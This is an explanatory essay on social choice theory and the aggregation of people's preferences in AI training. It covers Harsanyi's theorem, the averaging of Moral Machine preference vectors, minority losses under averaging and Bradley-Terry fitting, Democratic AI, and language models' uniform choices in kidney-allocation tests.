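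Sen proved that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid Arrow's result unless one person's ratings can also be compared with another's. If a volunteer rates a short drive 8 and a client rates a delivery 8, a system that adds these ratings assumes that the two 8s mean the same thing. Once such comparisons are possible, many rules become available, and they differ in how they treat inequality.

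Halpern and colleagues' choice between 2 for everyone and a split of 3 and 1 shows the difference. The rows for 4 and 5 are added here:

| Benefit to each half | Sum | Product | Worse-off half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 and 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 and 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The utilitarian rule, which uses the sum, ranks equality level with 3 and 1 but below the other two options. Nash welfare, which uses the product, ranks equality above 3 and 1, level with 4 and 1, and below 5 and 1. A rule that puts the worst-off first, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, ranks equality above all three, and would still do so if the better-off half received a thousand.

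These functions also require different comparisons between people. Suppose a developer records the first half's benefits on a scale ten times smaller, so that 2 and 3 become 0.2 and 0.3. The sums for the first two options are then 2.2 and 1.3, so the sum now favours equality. The worse-off half gets 0.2 in the first option and 0.3 in the second, so the worst-off rule now favours inequality. The products are 0.4 and 0.3, in the same proportion as before. Ranking options by their product does not depend on the size of each person's units, although it needs a meaningful zero for each person. A careless choice of scale can reverse the decision under the other two functions.

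### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Many economists and philosophers have favoured the sum, but according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, even leading utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick took it for granted. They credit John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it. The best known comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, and concerns choices between lotteries, whose outcomes depend on chance. It makes three assumptions:

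1. Each person values a lottery at the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The group's preferences, or those of an impartial observer judging on its behalf, work the same way.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities (plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking):

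W = a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 + … + a_n u_n

The third assumption means that the group's valuation can depend only on the individual utilities. The first two mean that a coin toss between two outcomes must be worth the average of the two, both to each person and to the group. Only a weighted sum of the utilities always has this property. The product, for example, does not. If one outcome gives two people utilities of 3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 3, the product is 3 for both outcomes, so the second assumption requires a coin toss between them to be worth 3 to the group. But the coin toss is worth 2 to each person, which makes the product 4.

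The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption in 1967. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright. But under the assumption, a group that is indifferent between the two patients cannot prefer the toss. The people who chose to flip a coin in the kidney survey by McElfresh and colleagues may have disagreed with Harsanyi about this. A defender can reply that a fair chance is itself a benefit and belongs in the description of the outcome. The theorem then still applies, but it can't be used to decide how much a fair chance is worth, so the developer has to make that judgment.

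Sen raised a second objection, about what the utilities measure. In the theorem, they describe how a person chooses between gambles. If two people benefit equally from a meal but one is much more cautious about risk, their utilities would differ. Adding such utilities therefore need not give total well-being.

The theorem also does not determine the weights. Equal weights require the further assumptions that people's units are comparable and that everyone counts equally. Harsanyi thought that the more facts are available about the people concerned, the less the weights depend on value judgements. Even then, the sum does not reflect how the benefits are distributed. Sen points out that a rule that maximises the total would give a smaller share of the money to someone who gets less enjoyment from each dollar, perhaps because of a disability, though many people would want that person to receive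 more.

### What this offers the designers of AI systems

Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory should guide how AI systems handle conflicting feedback. A developer who pools everyone's answers already uses an aggregation rule, often implicitly the Borda rule, so choosing one openly is better. They expect a system built this way to be fairer and more widely accepted. They also think it would be more accurate about facts, because a varied group is less likely to miss something.

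They propose several ways to combine people's judgments. Usually, one evaluator ranks a chatbot's answers to a question. A jury could rank them instead, with a stated rule combining the rankings before training. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict how people with different characteristics would rate an answer. The developer would run it for a sample that represents everyone affected and combine the predicted ratings. A system could even hold a simulated vote each time it has to act, which is close to what 412 Food Rescue's algorithm does when individual models vote on a donation. The advantage in each case is that the aggregation rule is a separate part, which people can inspect, criticise and replace.

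Conitzer and colleagues say it is an open question whether the norms of democratic voting, such as giving every vote equal weight, apply to AI feedback at all. They do not claim that the theory is ready to use, and they note that the practical decisions also raise legal and political issues.

In their June 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues describe further difficulties. An election puts every candidate on the ballot, but a learned system has to score options that nobody has compared. It does this with a formula fitted to the comparisons people have made, and the fitted formula may lack a good property that the voting rule had. Even unanimity can fail if the formula is a weighted sum of features, because the same few weights have to account for every comparison. The best overall fit can then rank one option above another although every respondent prefers the second, which no standard voting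 rule would do. Even a flawless score is only an intermediate step, because what matters is how the system behaves after training on it.

Pairwise comparisons also limit what any rule can achieve. Halpern and colleagues study a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which a number η measures how closely people's choices follow their interests. At η = 0 people choose at random, and when η is large they nearly always pick the option that benefits them more. If each person answers one question and η is large, no rule can guarantee more than about 2/η of the best achievable average benefit, or roughly a tenth for η = 20. A certain kind of lottery reaches this limit, while the Borda rule can guarantee no more than about half as much. These are worst cases, and a typical result could be much better. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably because hesitation suggests that little is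 at stake, and someone who never hesitates gives the same answer whether they stand to gain a little or a lot.

Consulting only a sample of people does not avoid Arrow's problem either. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models a system that receives a random selection of people's views on a random selection of issues, as a chatbot does in training. With two options per issue, following the majority in a large enough sample comes close to the best possible agreement with the whole population. With three or more options, versions of Arrow's conditions again conflict.

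These results let a developer work out which values a rule reflects. Someone who thinks that a near-copy of an option should never change the outcome can reject the Borda rule, and someone who wants to reward envy-free divisions can reject independence. Sen calls this "brinkmanship", because the theorist adds conditions until only one rule is left, just short of eliminating them all. But the theorems do not determine which conditions to adopt, and Arrow called the conditions in his own theorem value judgements.

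A developer also cannot avoid choosing a voting rule by letting people vote on which one to use. Suppose the 100 people in the first food vote judge each rule by the policy it would select. The 40 who want equal shares will favour a count of first choices, the 35 who want short routes will favour a runoff, and the 25 who want to put need first will favour the Borda rule. Their rankings of the three rules will match their rankings of the three policies, so each rule will select itself if it is used to decide the vote.

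## What is lost when conflicting views are averaged into one model?

A developer can try to avoid choosing between voting rules by merging everyone's views into one model before any vote takes place. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues proposed this in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) and tried it on answers from 1,303,778 people to the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each dilemma offers two outcomes that kill different groups, such as pedestrians crossing on a green light or the car's passengers, one of whom is a young girl. The dataset has 18,254,285 of these comparisons, about 14 per person. Some of the same researchers later adapted the approach to food donations at 412 Food Rescue.

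### The Moral Machine proposal

Noothigattu and colleagues describe each outcome by 23 numbers, which record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many of each type of character there are, from pregnant women to dogs. They fit a preference vector to each person's answers and take the plain average of the 1.3 million vectors. In an emergency, the car would use the average vector to score each possible outcome and choose the one with the highest score. They intend this method only for cases that engineering and the law leave open.

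The main reason for averaging is speed. A car with a split second to act cannot run a million models, but a developer can average them in advance.

An option's score is a weighted sum of its features, so its score under the average vector equals the average of its scores under people's individual vectors. If one option scores higher than another under everyone's vector, it also scores higher under the average. Averaging is therefore a version of the utilitarian sum that Harsanyi defended, in which the length of each person's vector measures how much they care.

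Averaging also reduces random error. Fourteen answers are too few to estimate one person's 23 weights accurately, and in simulations with only ten features, models fitted to 30 comparisons per person led to the right group decision 84 per cent of the time. But if the errors in each person's estimated weights are random, they mostly cancel out in an average over a million people.

Finally, the choice of voting rule stops mattering. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that when a single averaged model represents the population, the option with the highest score wins, or ties for first place, under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. In the food vote among equal shares, need first and shortest routes, three rules chose three different policies. With an averaged model, that could happen only through ties, because averaging removes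 the real disagreement before the vote, and the imaginary voters the model generates differ only by random noise.

To test how much averaging changes the result, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices with those of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. The two matched in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. With two options, a Borda count is a majority vote, so on this dataset the averaged model nearly always chose the majority's option. The test does not show who was in the minority, or whether it was the same people each time.

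Averaging can hide strong disagreement. Suppose half the people in a town give small pantries a weight of +1, the other half give them −1, and everyone gives travel time a weight of −0.2. The average weights are 0 for size and −0.2 for travel time, the same as if nobody cared about size. The service would therefore decide every donation by travel time, which everyone considers less important than size.

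### How often a minority wins

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how averaging affects a minority. They imagine two groups. Within each group, everyone has the same preference vector, which has length 1. The minority makes up a share α < 1/2 of the population.

Which of two options a person prefers depends only on the difference between the options' features. Feffer and colleagues assume that this difference is equally likely to point in any direction. Each preference vector then divides the possible directions into a half it favours and a half it does not. If the angle between two vectors is θ, they disagree on two wedges, each of angle θ, out of a full circle of 2π. The chance that they agree on a random pair of options is therefore

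agreement = (π − θ) / π

Two groups at 90 degrees agree on half of all cases, and two groups at 150 degrees agree on only a sixth.

The average vector lies between the two groups' vectors, so whenever it disagrees with the majority, the minority has won a dispute. The minority's share of the disputes is

(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority)

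If a minority of 30 per cent is at 90 degrees to the majority, the average, weighted 0.7 to the majority and 0.3 to the minority, is 23.2 degrees from the majority. The minority wins 23.2 / 90, or about 26 per cent, of the disputes. At 150 degrees, most of the minority's vector points against the majority's, so the average is only 18.8 degrees from the majority, and the minority wins 18.8 / 150, or about 12.5 per cent.

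| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority gets less than its share in every row, and it gets the least when it disagrees most, because the ranking of options depends only on the direction of the average. When the groups are directly opposed, the minority's vector shortens the average from 1 to 0.4 but doesn't change its direction, so the options are ranked in the same order as they would be without the minority.

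When disagreement is mild, a minority wins only slightly less than its proportional share of disputes. In the first example of preference vectors, the volunteer's and the charity employee's weights on travel and poverty are about 37 degrees apart. If 30 per cent of people thought like the employee and the rest like the volunteer, the employee's side would win about 29 per cent of disputes.

A utilitarian might object that counting disputes is the wrong test, since some matter more than others. Under averaging, the minority wins the disputes in which the majority has least at stake. If the gap between two options' scores measures what a person has at stake, then at 90 degrees the minority wins 26 per cent of the disputes but 39 per cent of what it has at stake in them. At 150 degrees the objection fails. The minority wins only 11 per cent of what it has at stake, because the cases it cares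 about most are largely the ones the majority cares about most too.

Averaging still gives this minority more than a majority vote, which would give it nothing. Feffer and colleagues note that taking the median of each weight, a common defense against manipulation, also lets the majority win every dispute in their model. Picking one person at random and using that person's weights would give the minority exactly its share.

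### When people exaggerate

These results assume that people are honest. Feffer and colleagues also ask what happens if each group can report any vector of length 1. They look for a *pure equilibrium*, a pair of reports in which neither group could do better by changing its own.

The majority can always cancel the minority's influence by exaggerating its report so that the average falls exactly on its true vector. If a 30 per cent minority has a vector at 90 degrees to the majority's, the majority has to report a vector 25.4 degrees further from the minority than its real one. The minority's best reply is to keep reporting its true vector, since any other report would leave the average even further from what it wants, but it still loses every dispute.

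By the same reasoning, the majority wins every dispute in any pure equilibrium that exists. If it were losing any disputes, it could switch to the report that wins them all, so the situation would not be an equilibrium.

A pure equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than

180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α))

The limit is about 155 degrees for a minority of 30 per cent and about 125 degrees for one of 45 per cent. Beyond it the groups are nearly opposed, and if the majority exaggerates in one direction, the minority may be able to pull the average round the other side. At least one group then always has a reason to change its report, and the model does not predict where the average will end up.

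Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group need not conspire, as long as they know the relative sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. That seems more plausible for a small panel than for the Moral Machine, because one of the 23 participants at 412 Food Rescue could have moved the average noticeably, while one person among 1.3 million can hardly move it. Respondents also compare options rather than state a vector, so they would have to work out which false answers produce the exaggeration they want.

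### What depends on the simplifying assumptions

The analysis extends to more than two features, because Feffer and colleagues prove that any pure equilibrium still lies in the plane containing the two groups' true vectors. The majority's ability to put the average where it wants also follows from the geometry, so it does not depend on which options come up.

The figures of 26 and 12.5 per cent are less robust. If real cases fall mostly in one part of the disputed region, the minority could win far more or far less. The figures also depend on the vectors being equally long. In Noothigattu and colleagues' method, a person who answers more consistently gets a longer vector and so has more influence on the average. If the minority's vectors were twice as long as the majority's, a 30 per cent minority at 90 degrees would win 45 per cent of disputes. This extra influence is appropriate if consistency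 shows how much people care, but it may only show that they apply a simple rule.

Groups are not uniform either. Feffer and colleagues say that they assume uniformity only to simplify the analysis, and that variation within groups would not make the problems disappear. But variation does change the result, because a group whose members differ has a shorter average vector than a united one, so a united minority does better against a divided majority. And if people's vectors are spread symmetrically around a single centre, with no separate camps, the average vector gives the majority's choice on every pair. The 98.2 per cent match suggests that the Moral Machine data are closer to this pattern than to two distant groups.

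### Pooling the answers

Averaging vectors requires a model of each person. The more common method is to fit a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's answers. If nothing limits the scores, this model ranks options in the same order as the Borda rule. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof.

Suppose that people compare every pair of options equally often, and that each option i has its own score p_i, which the fit can set freely. At the best fit, the model must predict exactly as many wins for each option as the option had. If it predicted too few, raising the score would improve the fit, and if it predicted too many, lowering the score would. So for every option i,

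Σ_j p_i / (p_i + p_j) = Σ_j (share of people who prefer i to j)

where j runs over i's rivals. The right-hand side is i's Borda score divided by the number of people. Now add ½ to both sides, as if i had also faced itself and tied. The left-hand side becomes

f(p_i), where f(t) = Σ_j t / (t + p_j)

and j now runs over all the options, so f is the same function for every i. Since f(t) rises with t, an option with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

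If an option is compared with some rivals more often than others, its score depends more on how much support it gets against those rivals. A developer who chooses which pairs to ask about therefore sets part of the voting rule.

Such a count rewards broad acceptability. Suppose 60 of 100 people rank the food policies in the order "equal shares", "need first", "shortest routes", and the other 40 rank them "need first", "shortest routes", "equal shares". A majority prefers "equal shares", but "need first" wins by 140 points to 120 because nobody ranks it last. Many people would call this a fair compromise, and it protects the 40 from the policy they like least. Halpern and colleagues report the classic complaint that an option with broad, lukewarm approval can beat a distinctive one with strong supporters and strong opponents.

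### Near-copies

The same count favours an option that appears on the list twice, as equal shares did when the service offered it on both Mondays and Tuesdays. Everyone in that example slightly preferred Mondays, but the effect also occurs when people are split evenly between the two days. Each version of equal shares then gets 155 points, while need first and shortest routes get 145 each. This is because each version gains 50 points from being compared with the other, while need first gains only 35 from being compared with equal shares a second time.

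With chatbots, as Halpern and colleagues point out, the number of near-copies of an answer depends partly on how the developer sampled the options.

They also describe a correction, which weights each option by the share of the space of possible options that lies closer to it than to any other. In the food example, each version of equal shares might get a weight of a half. An option's score is then its average support against a rival drawn at random according to these weights, and drawing the option itself counts as a tie. Need first gets 53 per cent, each version of equal shares 52 per cent and shortest routes 45 per cent, the same as before the split.

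The developer still has to decide when two options are alike. Two wordings of the same policy clearly are, but two pantries with almost identical features may serve different families, and a pantry should not lose influence over the scores because a similar one opens nearby.

### When the option that everyone prefers loses

Fitting a separate score to each option only works for options that people have compared. To score new donations and new pantries, a developer has to calculate scores from their features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the best-fitting scores can then contradict a preference that everyone shares.

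Here is a small case, constructed for illustration. Two thirds of respondents always choose the pantry in the poorer area, and one third always choose the nearer one. They compare every pair from this list:

| Pantry | Poverty rate | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 minutes |
| B | 10.5% | 9.5 minutes |
| C | 55% | 25 minutes |
| D | 60% | 35 minutes |

Everyone prefers B to A, since B is both nearer and in a slightly poorer area. But the best-fitting weights are about +0.005 for each percentage point of poverty and +0.023 for each minute of travel. The system therefore rewards longer drives, which nobody wants, and scores A above B.

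This happens because in every pair except A and B, the poorer area is also further away, and two thirds of people choose it. The model can therefore use distance as a stand-in for poverty. Distance fits better because two thirds also prefer D to C, and those pantries differ much more in distance than in poverty. Only the comparison of A and B is evidence against rewarding distance, and since those two pantries are nearly identical, correcting the mistake would hardly improve the overall fit. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares the situation to a limited budget that goes mostly to comparisons between very different options and to the most frequent kinds of comparison.

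Averaging individual vectors would avoid this error. If one person cares only about poverty and another only about distance, the vectors fitted to them would both favour B, and so would their average.

More flexible formulas do not remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy construct cases where polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks fail. These are worst cases, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) found the same kind of error in real data. Their paper, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, uses votes in which five people ranked four statements that a language model had written for a group discussion. A Bradley-Terry model with 768 features reversed 2.2 per cent of the unanimous preferences and 22.7 per cent of the other majority preferences. A method that penalises reversals directly reduced these figures to 0.4 and 1.7 per cent. The comparison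 favours that method because it is designed to minimise reversals, but it shows that most of the errors were avoidable with the same features.

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, which fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the option that wins the most majority contests, among those that a weighted sum of the features could put there without overriding a unanimous preference. This works if each person's own ranking fits such a sum.

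Changing the questions may be easier. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a pooled weighted sum respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and the distance between the two options is the same in every pair. In the example, this means also asking about poor areas nearby and rich areas far away. Lee and colleagues generated their pairs of charities at random, which should help. A developer who learns from a dispatcher's past decisions, however, gets only the pairs that happened to arise in the city.

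### What comparisons leave out

A few people with a great deal at stake can lose to many with little at stake, as in the earlier case of ten people against 90. The lost benefit can be large even if the model fits people's comparisons perfectly. Suppose plan A brings food to a district that otherwise gets none. It is worth 1 to each of the 30 people in every 100 who live there and nothing to anyone else. Plan B shortens the queues elsewhere, which is worth 0.05 to each of the other 70. If η, which measures how closely choices follow interests in the model, is 20, the 30 practically always choose A and the 70 choose B about 73 per cent of the time. Plan A gets 49 per cent of the answers and narrowly loses. The average benefit is then 0.035 per person instead of 0.30, about 12 per cent of what the service could have achieved.

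The worst such loss is called *distortion*. It is the highest possible ratio of the best option's average benefit to the chosen option's, over all the benefits that could have produced the same answers. In this example the ratio is 8.6. Choosing the narrow loser would be no safer, since the people with a great deal at stake might just as well prefer the winner. The earlier limit on what the Borda rule can guarantee implies that pooled Bradley-Terry fitting with free scores has a distortion of at least about η when η is large. Halpern and colleagues report that this distortion grows at most in proportion to η².

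Averaging separate vectors can also do better here. The 70 people hesitate, so with enough answers from each person, their fitted vectors would be short and plan A would win. This advantage disappears if the developer rescales all vectors to the same length, as in the model by Feffer and colleagues, or if everyone always chooses the option that benefits them even slightly more. Halpern and colleagues mention that information could also come from how long people take to answer and from questions that ask for the best of three options.

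### When averaging is reasonable

Averaging works well when people agree on what matters and differ moderately on how much. If one person would accept ten extra minutes of driving to reach a much poorer neighbourhood and another would accept twenty, a system that accepts fifteen is a sensible compromise. In such cases, minorities win close to their proportional share of disputes, and random errors cancel. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that a rule that always follows the majority's vector would switch completely from one group's view to the other's when a group grows from 49 to 51 per cent, and that in many applications a result in between may be better.

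The case is weaker when people want opposite things, as in the town divided over small pantries. It is also weaker when respondents stand to gain from the result and can guess how others will answer, or when there is only one decision to make. A minority gets something for taking part if it wins a quarter of its disputes over a thousand food deliveries, but not if the only decision goes against it.

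A developer who has fitted individual models can check for most of these problems before merging the models. The angles between the vectors show whether people fall into opposed camps, and a simulation on realistic donations shows how many disputes each camp would win. Both checks require more answers per person than the Moral Machine collected. Noothigattu and colleagues report that many participants at 412 Food Rescue answered up to 100 comparisons, and that the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. For the Moral Machine, later researchers improved predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. That assumption also pulls each estimate towards the typical one, so a person with unusual views and only 14 answers will look more typical than they are.

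## What happens when the system follows the majority?

Averaging people's preference vectors usually leaves a minority with some influence. A developer could instead train a system to do what most people prefer, which is easier to explain but doesn't guarantee a minority any influence. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI system to win votes. Language models can unintentionally have a similar effect when they always give the same answer to a question that divides people.

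### A rule trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a neural network to share out the returns on a group investment. Four people play ten rounds. In each round, every player receives some coins, puts some of them into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and an allocation rule divides it among the players. One player, chosen at random as the "head", gets 10 coins a round. The other three, the "tails", each get the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group.

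Koster and colleagues used three standard rules as baselines. Suppose the head puts in 5 of 10 coins, and each tail puts in both of their 2 coins. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6, which the rules divide as follows (calculated here):

| Rule | Head gets | Each tail gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian (equal shares) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian (in proportion to coins put in) | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian (in proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player put in) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

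Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, a player who puts in a coin gets back only 0.4 of it, so people are tempted to keep their coins and share in what others contribute, and contributions fell as the game went on. The libertarian rule makes contributing profitable for everyone, but the head has the most to invest, so their lead grows. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head in this example loses half of what they put in, and real players in that role contributed less when the tails were poorer.

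To train their own rule, Koster and colleagues needed far more games than people could play. They used data from about 4,000 earlier participants to build simulated players that imitated how people contribute. The simulated players also voted between pairs of rules, according to the formula

P(vote for A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 (a − b)))

where a and b are what the player received from the fund over the whole game under rules A and B, as a multiple of the coins they got each round. The target was the expected number of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other hand-written rules in a simulated tournament.

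The formula strongly favours poorer players. If everyone is indifferent between two rules, and the network moves one coin from a head with 10 coins a round to a tail with 2, the tail's chance of voting for the network's rule rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The head's chance falls only to 46.5 per cent, because one coin matters less to someone with ten. The formula also gives the network little incentive to help a player who will almost certainly vote against its rule. If the head has only a 1.5 per cent chance of voting for the rule, taking another coin from the head lowers that chance by about 0.2 of a percentage point.

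Koster and colleagues then tested the finished rule on new players, who played one game under it and one under a rival before voting.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated players who only maximise their own earnings | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The human referees were 61 former players who trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. When poorer players gave generously relative to what they had, the referees rewarded them less than the learned rule did.

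The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, because it pays people according to the fraction of their coins they put in. But it returns almost nothing to anyone who puts in less than about half.

### Who gained and who lost

In unequal games, the learned rule helped the poorer players at the expense of the richer one. It also penalised anyone, rich or poor, who held back most of their coins. It was least popular where inequality was greatest. When the poorer players had 2 coins each, 43.5 per cent of players preferred it to the liberal egalitarian rule, according to the preprint by Koster and colleagues. In the two most unequal conditions combined, its share was 47.4 per cent, not reliably different from a tie.

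The rule learned from votes that mainly reflected what players wanted for themselves, not what they judged fair. In a questionnaire after the vote, players said which rule would be better for them, which was fairer and which would help everyone. All three answers predicted how they voted, but the answer about their own benefit was by far the best predictor.

A selfish majority made up of the three tails could have taken everything from the head. The network trained on purely self-interested players learned to do close to this, paying mostly the tails. It did badly with real people because the heads soon stopped contributing, which left everyone poorer, including the tails. The majority needs the head's cooperation because the head holds 10 of the group's 16 coins when the tails have 2 each.

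This protection came from the structure of the game. Patients waiting for a kidney and food pantries waiting for bread have nothing to withhold, so the majority loses nothing if a system leaves them out.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour "the many at the expense of the few". They consider this less of a problem in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they do in most societies. They suggest that a developer could add protections for minorities to the target, much as laws protect minorities in a democracy. Their supplement mentions constraints that would protect specific groups, without recommending or rejecting them. They add that the method is for designing policies and that people should still decide whether to adopt them.

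The argument about the disadvantaged does not help when the minority is poor. None of the reported votes comes from a game with three rich players and one poor one, so the experiment does not show how a learned rule would treat a poor minority.

The experiment also gave minorities a better chance than majority rule would have. After the vote, a lottery chose the rule for the final rounds, and each rule's chance equaled its share of the vote. A head outvoted three to one still had a one in four chance of playing under the rule they preferred. Koster and colleagues used a lottery so that nobody could gain by voting insincerely, but it also meant that any rule that received a vote could be chosen.

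In their later review of the field, Tacchetti and colleagues write that researchers who train on people's preferences must decide which groups to sample and how to combine their views. They say simple majority rule can disenfranchise people with legitimate minority views. They suggest choosing stakeholders carefully, using more sophisticated voting rules, and selecting representatives by lot. They add that training on votes leaves out deliberation, institutions and leadership, which are also part of democracy. They also describe a newer version of the method that does not need researchers to supply the rival rules, though it still learns from votes.

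A system can also be trained on a target that doesn't involve votes. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) describes a network that learned to maximise players' total return when allocating money from a shared pool. The players made roughly equal gains, although equality was not part of the target. As in the investment game, the total depended on what people chose to give back, so neglecting anyone for long reduced it.

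### Language models choosing between patients

Some of the clearest evidence of what happens to divided opinion comes from language models, which nobody trained to count votes. For *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 the same kidney decisions that people had faced in earlier surveys. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

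In the main test, each model chose between two patients in 14 cases and repeated the set 60 times. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Among people, 17.31 per cent of answers went against the majority's choice. For the eight models with reported figures, the share ranged from 0.24 per cent for Llama to 6.19 per cent for Claude.

The low figures in this comparison show that the models were consistent, not that they agreed with the human majority. The paper's appendix gives each model's answers case by case, and for seven of the eight models the reported figure matches how often the model departed from its own most common answer. A model could therefore have a low figure and still consistently disagree with most people.

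The models generally made the same choice as the human majority when patients differed only in age or only in drinking, choosing the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Their choices often differed from the majority's when patients had different numbers of dependants. Most people favoured the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the one with fewer. GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more dependants when nothing else differed, but chose differently from the majority when the patients also differed in age or drinking.

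Models could also consistently make opposite choices. Given a choice between an 18-year-old with no dependants and a 32-year-old with two, GPT-4o chose the 18-year-old every time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old 97 per cent of the time. If one hospital used GPT-4o and another used Gemini, a patient's chances would depend on which company supplied the software.

A model can choose firmly without following a settled principle. When the researchers reordered the 14 cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its preferred patient in 43 per cent of them. When they swapped the order of the patients' descriptions, Claude changed its preferred patient in 36 per cent.

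The models also made fewer trade-offs than people. In another test, they compared eight types of patient who were young or old, drank rarely or often, and were either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People generally put age first, but could prefer an older patient to a younger one who drank heavily and was in remission. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health, while Llama and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. On cases that had sharply divided people in earlier research, most models often chose the patient preferred by the minority.

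*Who Gets the Kidney?* defends its comparison of a single model with a crowd on the grounds that a hospital would consult the same model again and again. This seems right, even though a person who answered the same question 60 times would also be fairly consistent, as the repeated kidney surveys showed. The model would decide cases that many different people used to decide, so it could have more effect than a person without being more consistent.

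### Coin flips and fine-tuning

Of the models that rarely chose the coin flip, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less often than people did. When the researchers replaced the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", the models still nearly always picked a patient.

The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller open models, training them further on 30 decisions from each of 132 people (3,960 in total), and tested them on ten more decisions from each person. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58 to 77 per cent accuracy when people had to choose a patient, and from 45 to 66 per cent when they could flip a coin. A simple decision tree trained only on these data did about equally well.

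Fine-tuning also moved the models towards people's views on drinking and dependants and taught them to flip the coin, but they often flipped it in the wrong cases. More than 60 per cent of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped. A developer could therefore match people's overall rate of indecision and still have a system that flips coins when people would choose a patient.

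### What newer models do

In a follow-up, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), three of the same researchers, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, got a very different result. They tested 12 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, some both with and without extended reasoning. Of the two patients, one had no harmful habits, and the other had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs but had since stopped.

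Among people, 67.6 per cent gave the kidney to the first patient, 3.2 per cent gave it to the second, and about 29 per cent preferred to decide at random. Most of the models decided at random nearly every time. With extended reasoning, the models chose the first patient only 9.4 per cent of the time. Like people, they answered that patients were responsible for their habits, but they rated the unfairness of using this against them at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with people's 3.9.

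Hosseini and colleagues found that the wording did not explain the contrast with the earlier coin-flip result. They attribute the contrast to the scenario, in which the patients differ only in a habit that the models do not take into account.

These models toss a coin, so they are not too decisive in the ordinary sense, but their answers are just as uniform as before. Only about three people in ten favour a coin toss, yet it has become the policy in almost every case, and the two thirds who would favour the first patient have almost no influence. A system can give two patients an equal chance without giving competing views a share of the decisions, and so ignore most people's opinions.

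Llama 4 Scout was an exception, but it went to the other extreme. It almost always chose the first patient and never decided at random, even though only two-thirds of people favored that patient.

Tests on other moral questions show a similar pattern. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule, and found that newer models from most developers sided with the rule more firmly than older ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which larger models agreed closely with people's overall preferences in the Moral Machine but exaggerated them until they were almost all-or-nothing. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that leading models agree with one another on ethical questions more than human annotators do. If all models lean the same way, buying a different one will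 not help the people who disagree.

### How 60/40 becomes 100/0

The same thing can happen with much simpler systems. Suppose ten dispatchers handle equal numbers of food donations. Six always choose the nearest pantry and four always choose the neediest. When these are different pantries, the neediest one gets the food 40 per cent of the time. The food service then replaces the dispatchers with a system that learns their most common choice. Now the neediest pantry gets nothing unless it is also the nearest, even though no dispatcher has changed their mind.

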